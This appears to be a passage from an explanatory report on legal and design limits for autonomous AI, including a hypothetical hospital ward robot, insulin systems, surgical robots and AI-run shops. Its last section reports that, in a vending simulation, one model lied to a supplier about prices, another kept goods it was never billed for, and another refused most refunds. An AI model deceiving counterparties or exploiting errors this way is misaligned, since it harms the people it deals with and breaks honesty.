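RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, distinguishes direct control from supervisory control. Under direct control the AI waits for a person, while under supervisory control a person can only intervene. A system under supervisory control can satisfy Article 14 even though no person makes its individual decisions.

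The chapter also describes cases where real-time human control makes a device less safe. An eye-surgery robot may have to move faster or more accurately than a surgeon can, so the chapter recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of the robot's results. A sudden stop may also be unsafe when a robot is holding a patient.

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date in July. The table shows how the new dates might affect the hypothetical ward robot. Its categories are a rough guide, since classification depends on the intended use of each part.

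| Hypothetical function | Likely category | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Triage emergency patients | Stand-alone high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Advise on treatment, as a medical device that needs outside certification | High-risk product | 2 August 2028 |
| Stop the wheeled base before it hits someone | Safety component of a machine | Equivalent machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
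| Reorder gloves | Probably not high-risk | No date |

The machinery row differs because the July regulation moved machines out of the AI Act's main regime. AREA (2026), a trade association, notes that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission must then add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this should spare manufacturers a second assessment while keeping the AI requirements.

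High-risk systems put on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its maker and the organisations using it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public hospital that buys early may therefore gain time, but only until then.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

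Health data have extra protection. A solely automated decision of this kind can use them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. If the hypothetical ward robot used a patient's diagnosis to cancel their ride home, the decision might fall under Article 22 because it could strand a frail patient, while an answer about lunch wouldn't.

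Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when human approval is only a token step. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, an agency that produced credit scores for lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By similar reasoning, a robot's recommendation could count as the decision if a clerk accepts it every time. Proposed amendments to the GDPR had not become law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the July changes to the AI Act.

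### Deals made by an electronic agent

Contract law reserves much less to people. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

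If the hypothetical ward robot orders 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, the hospital may therefore have to pay for them. The model statute lets an individual withdraw from a transaction with someone else's program after making a mistake, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. This protects a person who mistypes an order on a supplier's website, but not a hospital whose own program orders too much.

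Courts can sometimes set aside a contract because of a mistake, but this is hard to rely on. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to do so, because the programmer who set the price had not known that the other side would be trading by mistake. Under that approach, a supplier acting in good faith may be able to enforce an absurd order that its software accepted.

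*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned wrong information from an airline's chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days after the ticket was issued, so Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, didn't allow refunds after travel.

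Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or a fixed page. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

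The decision is narrower than many summaries suggest. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. The tribunal made the airline pay for the chatbot's wrong answer, but it didn't hold that every chatbot promise is a contract or that a person had to approve the chatbot's answers.

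Some newer business laws require a person to be available. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a California law, signed in September 2026, that covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a human agent within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. The law exempts hospital communications about care. Another new California law requires human review of automated employment decisions.

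### Who pays when a patient is hurt

A patient injured by a medical robot may have claims against the clinician, the operator and the maker. Clinicians are liable if their care falls below the standard expected of a competent professional. The operator, usually the hospital, is generally liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures in maintenance, training or staffing. The maker is liable for defects in the product and for inadequate warnings. More than one can be liable for the same injury, and the details vary by country and state.

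Suppose a ward robot gives a dose to the wrong patient. If a nurse approved the handover without checking the wristband, the nurse may have been negligent, and the hospital would usually share the liability as employer. If the hospital had switched off the barcode check to save time, the claim against the hospital itself would be stronger. If the scanner misread a clean barcode, the patient could sue the maker.

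In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine can shift responsibility towards the clinician. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient. The rule makes less sense when no doctor stands between the device and the patient.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, moves some of the burden to makers. It treats software as a product and holds makers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. The claimant still has to show a defect, although a court may presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

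Oversight rules can also affect who pays when a high-risk system causes harm. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that it will matter how far the overseer followed the maker's instructions. A nurse assigned to watch a ward robot could therefore be asked why nobody pressed the stop button, even if the nurse had no part in the robot's decision.

### The clinician as a liability sink

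Laws that require a human decision can leave a clinician liable for a decision that was really the machine's. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* uses the term "liability sink" for a frontline worker who absorbs all the liability for harm in which an AI system was a major cause. According to the paper, clinicians should be liable for their decisions, but they may be held liable without understanding enough about how a tool reached its output to judge whether that output was right.

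One solution is to stop requiring a clinician's signature when the clinician adds little. The paper proposes that software for examining bowel biopsies could report a normal result on its own if its confidence was high and the earlier camera examination had also looked normal. If the camera examination had shown something abnormal, a pathologist would review the biopsy. Pathologists would not have to approve the results the software reported on its own or take the blame for errors in them.

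This would move some of the problem elsewhere, since the paper concedes that clinicians who audit the cases for the device company could become liability sinks instead. It would also conflict with laws that reserve the diagnosis to a licensed person, so some places would have to change the law first. (Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops AI for pathology.)

Another reply is to keep the signature and make sure the person has a real chance to disagree. AB 1979 puts part of this duty on the institution, which must take reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's independent judgement when AI informs care. Holland & Knight warn that human review may offer little protection if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation. The FDA's fourth condition also requires that the clinician be able to review the reasons for a recommendation. But none of these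 rules guarantees that a busy clinician will have time to do so.

Legislators could also protect clinicians from their employers. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) discussed a bill that would bar employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding an AI system or relying on it. At a committee meeting in April, participants worried that the bill would shift all professional accountability from workers to employers. An amended version kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so it would not protect a nurse from a patient's negligence claim.

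Someone other than the person who makes a decision can pay for a resulting claim. The American Medical Association argues that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The hypothetical hospital could keep requiring a nurse's approval for handing over a dose, promise to cover claims against any nurse who followed the procedure, and negotiate for the robot's maker to reimburse it when the robot was at fault. The hospital couldn't take over the nurse's responsibility to the licensing board for a careless check.

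## Writing limits on clinical and physical actions

Once a hospital knows which decisions the law reserves to people, it has to write limits on how its robot may handle the others. A manager might start with "Bring patients their medicines promptly and help the nurses keep them comfortable." A nurse would know what this leaves out. Software can also act on the instruction, but no program can check whether the robot obeyed it, because "promptly" and "comfortable" have no fixed meaning.

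A checkable limit refers to something a program can look up or measure, such as a badge number, the time or the force on an arm. The table replaces the instruction with limits for the hypothetical ward robot. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of limit | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Carry a locked drawer from the pharmacy to ward 4, 5 or 6; steady a patient once a nurse approves |
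| Absolute prohibitions | Never unlock a drawer without a valid staff badge; never move a patient with no nurse present |
| Numerical cap | Travel no faster than 0.8 metres per second |
| Condition on the patient | Steady only patients who are awake, weigh under 100 kg and have no recent fracture |
| Condition on the place | Stay out of isolation rooms |
| Expiry date | Permission to steady patients ends on 31 March unless the ward manager renews it |
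| Total over time | Carry no more than 40 opioid doses to one ward in 24 hours |
| Default for all other cases | Do not act; ask the nurse in charge |

Because nobody can foresee every case, the robot should have a list of permitted actions and ask about anything else. A case the hospital forgot then leads only to a phone call, whereas a list of prohibitions would let the robot act without asking. Utah's AI prescribing pilots also work from a list of permitted drugs. The exception is a robot that is already holding someone, which should fall back on the movement the hospital has tested.

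Prohibitions are useful even when the robot already asks about everything unlisted, because they still apply if a hurried nurse approves a prohibited action. A limit on the total over time guards against deliveries that are reasonable individually but excessive together. For example, ten deliveries of ten opioid doses could each look reasonable and still leave 100 doses in a ward cupboard.

### The delegation envelope

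A robot can obey every cap in the table and still do the wrong thing, such as delivering a drawer that the pharmacy cancelled an hour ago. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) formally defines the delegation envelope in a way that covers such cases. An action is inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions. The table applies them to the hypothetical robot's first task, carrying a locked drawer of medicines to a ward.

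| Condition | What it requires | Carrying the drawer (hypothetical) | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The task and what counts as success are clear | The request identifies one drawer, one ward and a deadline | Two drawers are waiting for the same ward |
| Evidentiary | The action rests on permitted, current and traceable sources | The pharmacy system showed the order as active within the last five minutes | The robot relies on this morning's list |
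| Procedural | The agent uses approved tools and steps, with a way to stop or go back | The lock is closed, the route is approved, and an unclaimed drawer returns to the pharmacy | The lock sensor gives no reading |
| Institutional | The agent's role gives it the authority, and any required approval exists | The ward accepts robot deliveries, and the opioid total is under the cap | The permission expired yesterday |

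In symbols, the envelope is D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}. A is the set of actions the agent could take, the Greek letters stand for the four conditions in the table's order, and ∧ means "and". An action that fails one condition is outside the envelope, however well it meets the other three. Suppose a doctor in the corridor tells the robot to take a drawer to ward 5 at once. The request is clear and the route is approved, but the pharmacy system shows no order, so the robot has to call the pharmacy even though the doctor is probably right.

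The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks for approval at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a new fare by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200, but it may not buy the ticket.

Often the agent can't be certain that a condition holds, because it has to interpret speech or a badly written note. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which an action is inside the envelope if

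Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)).

R(a) scores the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. All four conditions must hold together with that confidence, which is stricter than applying the threshold to each one separately. As an invented example, if the four conditions are independent and each is 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 96%. If the hospital requires 95% for dressings and 99% for medicines, the robot may deliver the dressings but needs human approval to deliver the medicines. To reach 99% overall, each condition would have to be about 99.75% likely.

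Armesto and Kolb don't propose values for α, and they acknowledge that the underlying estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed. A robot that reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time would pass a test it should fail. When it has a choice, a hospital should base a limit on a fact that can be looked up, such as whether the lock is closed, and rely as little as possible on the model's estimate.

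The definition also covers sequences. Each step must be inside the envelope, and the whole sequence must meet further rules, such as limits on order, accumulated risk and separation of duties. For instance, a company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Similarly, the hypothetical hospital could let the robot record that a drawer left the pharmacy but require a nurse's badge to record that it arrived, so that the robot can't record a lost drawer as delivered.

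As long as the available actions stay the same, adding a requirement to any of the four conditions can only shrink the envelope or leave it unchanged. New actions can expand it, so if a software update adds both a stricter weight limit and a new way of gripping, the hospital should review the update as an expansion.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both authors are executives at a company that develops related software. They point out that an authorised action can still be harmful if the institution's policy is bad.

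### Recording permissions and the evidence for them

In the health professions, "scope of practice" means the tasks that a practitioner, such as a nurse or paramedic, may perform. Liu and Liu adapt the term for machines. Their "automation scope of practice" is a document that records what a system may do and under which conditions. A second document, the "autonomy safety case", links these permissions to evidence from the place where the system will work and states the remaining risks.

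*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how to fill in the first document. The hospital splits a workflow into separate tasks and gives each one a provisional tier, based on the task's clinical risk, urgency and reliance on a physician's judgement, and on how easily someone can check the output. It then considers whether severe or irreversible harm, uncertainty or possible bias calls for a stricter tier. Finally, it specifies who may act on the output, who must supervise and when to escalate.

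| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provide information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing |
| 1 | Draft or summarise material that a clinician can easily check | Clinical notes, medication histories |
| 2 | Offer analysis that a clinician must explicitly accept before acting | Warnings about drug interactions |
| 3 | Start predefined steps within the hospital's rules | Follow-up appointments, monitoring reminders |

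Pan and colleagues would move an action to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or the case falls outside the conditions in which the hospital validated the tool. A reminder about a routine blood test might be tier 3 for a stable outpatient but need a clinician's review if the last result is missing. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, suggests further entries for each automated function, including its known failure modes, the plan for handing control to a person, who can override it and which supervisor is accountable.

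For the drawer deliveries, the hypothetical hospital's scope-of-practice record might cover three wards between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., name the chief pharmacist as supervisor and expire after six months. The safety case would have to support the claim that a late or lost drawer won't seriously harm anyone. Trial runs in the building could show how often deliveries are late, and staff could hide a drawer to see how quickly the ward notices. An urgent antibiotic could still get stuck in a lift, so the record would reserve urgent drugs for porters.

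Results from a hospital with newer lifts would provide little evidence about the claim. If the ward later stopped responding to reports of missing drawers, the claim would lose its support even though the robot hadn't changed. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when its supporting conditions fail. In their paper on recoverability, they add that a system with reduced authority should keep monitoring, tracking unfinished tasks and alerting people. A robot that loses its permission halfway to the ward should therefore stop delivering but still report where the drawer is.

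Software updates can also make a safety case out of date. Regulators authorise a device in the form its maker submitted. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a May 2026 announcement of a paper by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, warns that a robot that keeps learning may no longer match the form that was authorised. The safety case should therefore name the software version it covers.

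In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that also asks clinicians to define what an AI may do and to make its authority depend on evidence and continued performance. Kallur points out in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework isn't binding. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether their two documents are practical and how they affect care.

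### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes already use machines that give insulin within written limits. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Glucose climbs when they get too little, and an overdose can make them unconscious or kill them. In these automated insulin delivery systems, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program adjusts the dose, and a pump delivers it.

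The program in Omnipod 5, one of these systems, automatically increases, decreases and pauses insulin based on current and predicted glucose, according to FDA (2025). Nobody approves these adjustments individually, so this looks like at least A3, bounded delegated action, on Liu and Liu's scale. But the system is a "hybrid", so the user still handles meals by entering how much carbohydrate they are about to eat and confirming the dose that a separate calculator suggests.

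The user also chooses a glucose target between 100 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and receives an alert if automated delivery reaches its maximum. Control-IQ, a rival system, can give at most one extra dose an hour to correct high glucose, and that dose cannot exceed 6 units.

If Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode and gives no more than the preprogrammed background rate of insulin, according to a device summary on Innolitics. It resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives. The device falls back to the ordinary treatment it was adjusting, rather than stopping insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none for long enough becomes dangerously ill.

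Even a small change to these limits needs evidence. The manufacturer, Insulet, needed FDA clearance to lower the minimum glucose target from 110 mg/dL to 100, and the review took 176 days. Its clinical evidence was a computer simulation in which performance at the new target was no worse, within a set margin, than real-world performance at the old one. The same update lets users stay in automated mode after they acknowledge a particular alert, which is more convenient and also removes an interruption.

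FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets requirements for all such programs, several of which resemble Armesto and Kolb's conditions:

- The program may take readings only from glucose sensors that the FDA has cleared for the purpose and may command only cleared pumps, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- It must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when it receives data outside the expected range.
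- It must store its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.
- The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the intended patients, test whether users can operate the device safely and plan their training.
- The label must name the compatible drugs and their concentrations, and must warn against use in children unless evidence shows that it is safe for them.

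FDA's *Product Classification* lists a separate category for programs that may only suspend and resume insulin. The same sensor and pump can therefore fall into different categories depending on whether the program may add insulin or only withhold it.

The clinical evidence for automated insulin delivery is much stronger than for any hospital robot described so far. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, includes a 13-week trial of Control-IQ by Wadwa et al. (2023). The researchers randomly assigned 68 children aged two to five to the system and 34 to standard care with a glucose sensor. The share of time the children's glucose stayed in the target range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ, and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. After adjustment, the difference was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval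 9.5 to 15.3), or about three more hours a day in range with Control-IQ.

*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a similar gain of 11.75 points. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.38 percentage points. The trials didn't show a clear reduction in low glucose during the day, with an estimated fall of 0.22 points and an interval from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.06. The interval excludes all but a tiny increase in lows, which is reassuring for a machine that can add insulin by itself.

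Evidence for type 2 diabetes is more limited. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) describes the studies as few and often small.

These trials compared whole systems with standard care, so they can't show how much each limit contributed. Insulin delivery is also an unusually good task to delegate. The program controls one drug and gets frequent readings of the glucose level it regulates. It can't remove insulin it has already delivered, but it can pause the next dose, and the user can eat sugar. The hypothetical ward robot has no comparable measure of a patient's comfort.

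UpDoc, the insulin agent that the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes what dose to take but doesn't control a pump, so in that respect it has narrower authority than a system that does. Clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a doctor's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times.

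### Autonomous surgery on pig organs

Surgery is harder to limit in this way, because a robot has to recognise tissue that looks different in every patient and a cut is permanent. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a system that performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. It completed the task on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been used in training.

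SRT-H controls a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally operates by hand. Every three seconds, one AI model uses camera images to choose the next step and expresses it in words, such as placing a second clip on the left tube. A second model turns those words into movements. The researchers trained both models on about 17 hours of human demonstrations, including deliberate mistakes and recoveries. In a video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier mistakenly reaches for both tubes at once, and the first model corrects it. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

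The robot carried out 17 clipping and cutting steps on each organ without anyone guiding its movements. But it paused for people to load clips and change tools, and it didn't perform the whole operation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though its movements were smoother.

SRT-H's eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, and ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* adds that the robot's wrist cameras were too bulky for keyhole surgery. SRT-H also didn't decide whether an animal needed surgery, when to abandon the procedure or how to treat a complication. *The robotic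 PIANO* points out that automating surgical subtasks under controlled conditions doesn't establish that a machine can manage an operation or a patient.

Operating on a live body adds practical problems. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes removing the gallbladders of two live pigs with instruments held by humanoid robots. The pigs' breathing and slight drift in the robot's base kept shifting the points around which the instruments pivoted. No clip applier fitted the robots, so the team applied the clips with conventional keyhole instruments.

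*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, which removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, chose which phase of the operation the system would perform and could take back control at any time. The robot then worked for 15 to 34 seconds and finished by cutting with an electrically heated instrument. The surgeon had to choose the phase because the system's own phase detector matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

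The robot could switch on the heated instrument only if five conditions were met at once: the model's signal was strong enough, the model had output the request twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, staff had armed the system, and the operator's interlock allowed it. A controller capped speed at 50 mm per second, although the surgeons' movements had reached about 110. The system would abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body. The largest deviation under the model's control was 0.84 mm. On the fourth rabbit, a controller stopped the arm near its joint limits before the model had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand.

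The same study shows that a hospital could choose one of the least safe versions of a system if its safety case relied on how accurately the system copied surgeons. In simulation, the researchers let progressively more of the image-processing model adapt to the surgeons' demonstrations. The average error in predicting the surgeons' movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 1 in 16 to 11 in 16.

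### Limits on speed, force and space

Existing robot safety standards limit movement regardless of the AI model's output. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life, but its 2014 edition excludes medical devices. If a maker sells a robot for treating or handling patients as a medical device, the IEC 60601 family of standards for medical electrical equipment generally applies, and many of the specific limits come from the maker's risk analysis. The hypothetical ward robot might need to meet more than one of these standards.

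The industrial standard limits a robot arm to 250 millimetres per second while someone close by is guiding it manually. At that speed, the person has a reasonable chance of moving away or releasing the control.

A robot working by itself can go faster if it keeps far enough from people to stop in time. The required distance is the sum of how far a person could walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels before it starts braking, its braking distance and an allowance for sensor error. The usual assumption is that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the hypothetical ward robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds:

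- the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m;
- the robot covers 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m before braking;
- it covers another 0.16 m while braking.

The robot must therefore start braking when someone is 1.04 metres away, plus the allowance for sensor error. In a two-metre corridor, it would stop for nearly everyone. At half the speed, with the same braking strength, the distance falls to 0.56 metres. A speed cap also determines how close the robot may come to people. The hospital can add fixed boundaries to the robot's map, such as a line outside an operating theatre that the robot may not cross.

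A robot that steadies a patient has to touch them, so it needs a limit on force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with factory workers, gives maximum forces for different parts of the body. When the robot presses someone against a surface, the limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification allows up to twice that force in a brief collision. It also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a narrow edge than through a wide pad.

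These figures are for adult workers and are based on the force at which healthy volunteers began to feel pain. An 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones could be injured by much less force, and a sedated patient might not react to the pain. The hospital would need a lower limit for its patients, but the robot also has to push hard enough to stop someone sliding off the bed, which takes more force for a heavier person. The hospital could measure that force in tests with weighted dummies. If the force needed to hold a patient of a given weight exceeds what a frail patient can safely bear, the scope-of-practice record should exclude frail patients of that weight.

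## Writing limits on spending, prices and contracts

The hypothetical ward robot also spends money. The hospital can adapt its existing purchasing rules, because organisations have always had to limit what their employees may buy.

### Limits made for people

Most organisations combine several controls on spending. A signing limit is the most an employee may commit without a more senior person's approval, such as $500 for a ward manager. Under separation of duties, the person who orders gloves doesn't also confirm their arrival and pay the invoice. A list of approved suppliers restricts purchases to companies that someone has checked, and a budget limits total spending for a month or a year.

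Payment cards already apply some of these controls automatically. *Control team spend* (Chechi, 2026), a guide for start-ups, describes limits for each person, cards that work only with certain merchants, and approval steps for larger purchases. Request Finance's *What spending controls are available for cards?* describes daily, monthly and yearly limits, and the card declines any payment that would exceed one of them. Such a card, or a list of approved suppliers, would work equally well for a robot.

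Signing limits work less well for AI agents than for employees because they depend partly on how slowly people work. An employee with a limit of $500 per order could place 40 orders in a day, but it would take hours, a colleague would probably notice, and the employee might be dismissed. An agent could place them all in a minute, and the threat of dismissal would not deter it.

If an organisation runs ten copies of an agent and each may spend $500 a day, it has authorised $5,000 a day, perhaps without anyone choosing that figure. The ward should therefore have a single budget that all the copies share. Hsu and colleagues raise a related problem with shared platforms, on which a bank's staff can build thousands of agents. If the platform's standard credentials allow too much, every agent built with them will have too much access. They propose that the platform's software enforce a limit that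 no agent can exceed.

Separation of duties is the hardest control to transfer, because a second AI model may share the first one's mistakes.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that had a budget but few other limits. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop at the agent's request.

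The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which had become a craze among customers. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, and it priced many of the cubes below what it had paid. Customers also talked it into discount codes, and it gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

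A spending cap would have limited how many cubes Claudius bought, but not the price at which it sold them. The shop also needed a minimum price, such as the cost on the invoice, which a program can look up. Discounts need a separate limit, because they cost the shop money without any payment going out.

Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much healthier business, with few loss-making weeks and new branches in New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

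Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. It made prices higher and waiting times longer, but more realistic. The research probably explains much of the better pricing, since the losses on cubes came from quoting without it. The newer models or their new web browser could explain the improvement in finding suppliers. Nobody can separate these effects properly, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period and customers grew tired of asking for discounts. The results are also weak evidence about agents that buy on their own, because Claudius dealt with every supplier through a person.

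The second phase also tried separation of duties between machines. Financial decisions needed approval from another agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up the whole price of an item. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. A hospital that used a copy of its purchasing agent to approve purchases could expect similar results.

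The two agents also nearly entered an illegal contract. An employee asked to fix a price now for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference. At $2 a pound it would have owed $540, and its possible loss had no upper limit. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

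A cap of $300 per contract would not have stopped this contract, because its stated value was less than the amount at risk. Limiting the kind of contract would be safer. An agent might buy listed goods at a fixed price for prompt delivery, and leave leases, subscriptions, price guarantees and job offers to a person. That rule would also have covered Claudius's attempt to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

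### Shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents more money and more authority. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. The founders signed the three-year, $7,500-a-month lease themselves. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna reports ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreeing to sell art on consignment and changing staff schedules, all without prior human approval.

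etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the AI store manager Luna had about $60,000 left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model had cost about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself.

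An AI agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm on a budget of $21,000. Within about a month, it had spent more than $16,000, including setup costs, and sold $5,700 of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A limit on the running total of orders would have helped if another program had kept count.

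The café later moved Mona to a newer model. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Results from the newest models are similar. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first because it lost only $89 per business on average. Few human businesses would make a profit in 77 hours either. But the ranking shows a problem with judging an agent by its losses alone, since the safest choice is to do nothing. A hospital that tracks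 its robot's overspending should also track the useful orders the robot didn't place.

Agents have made money in simpler settings. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the company's platform for AI-run businesses, reports that by late 2025 the best models could run an office vending machine at a profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a September simulation in which models had $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

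Some of the conduct behind those profits would be unacceptable in a hospital. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. A spending cap can't catch these acts, because they all save money. The hospital could have a program compare every price in the ward robot's messages to suppliers with the actual invoices, and hold any message that doesn't match.

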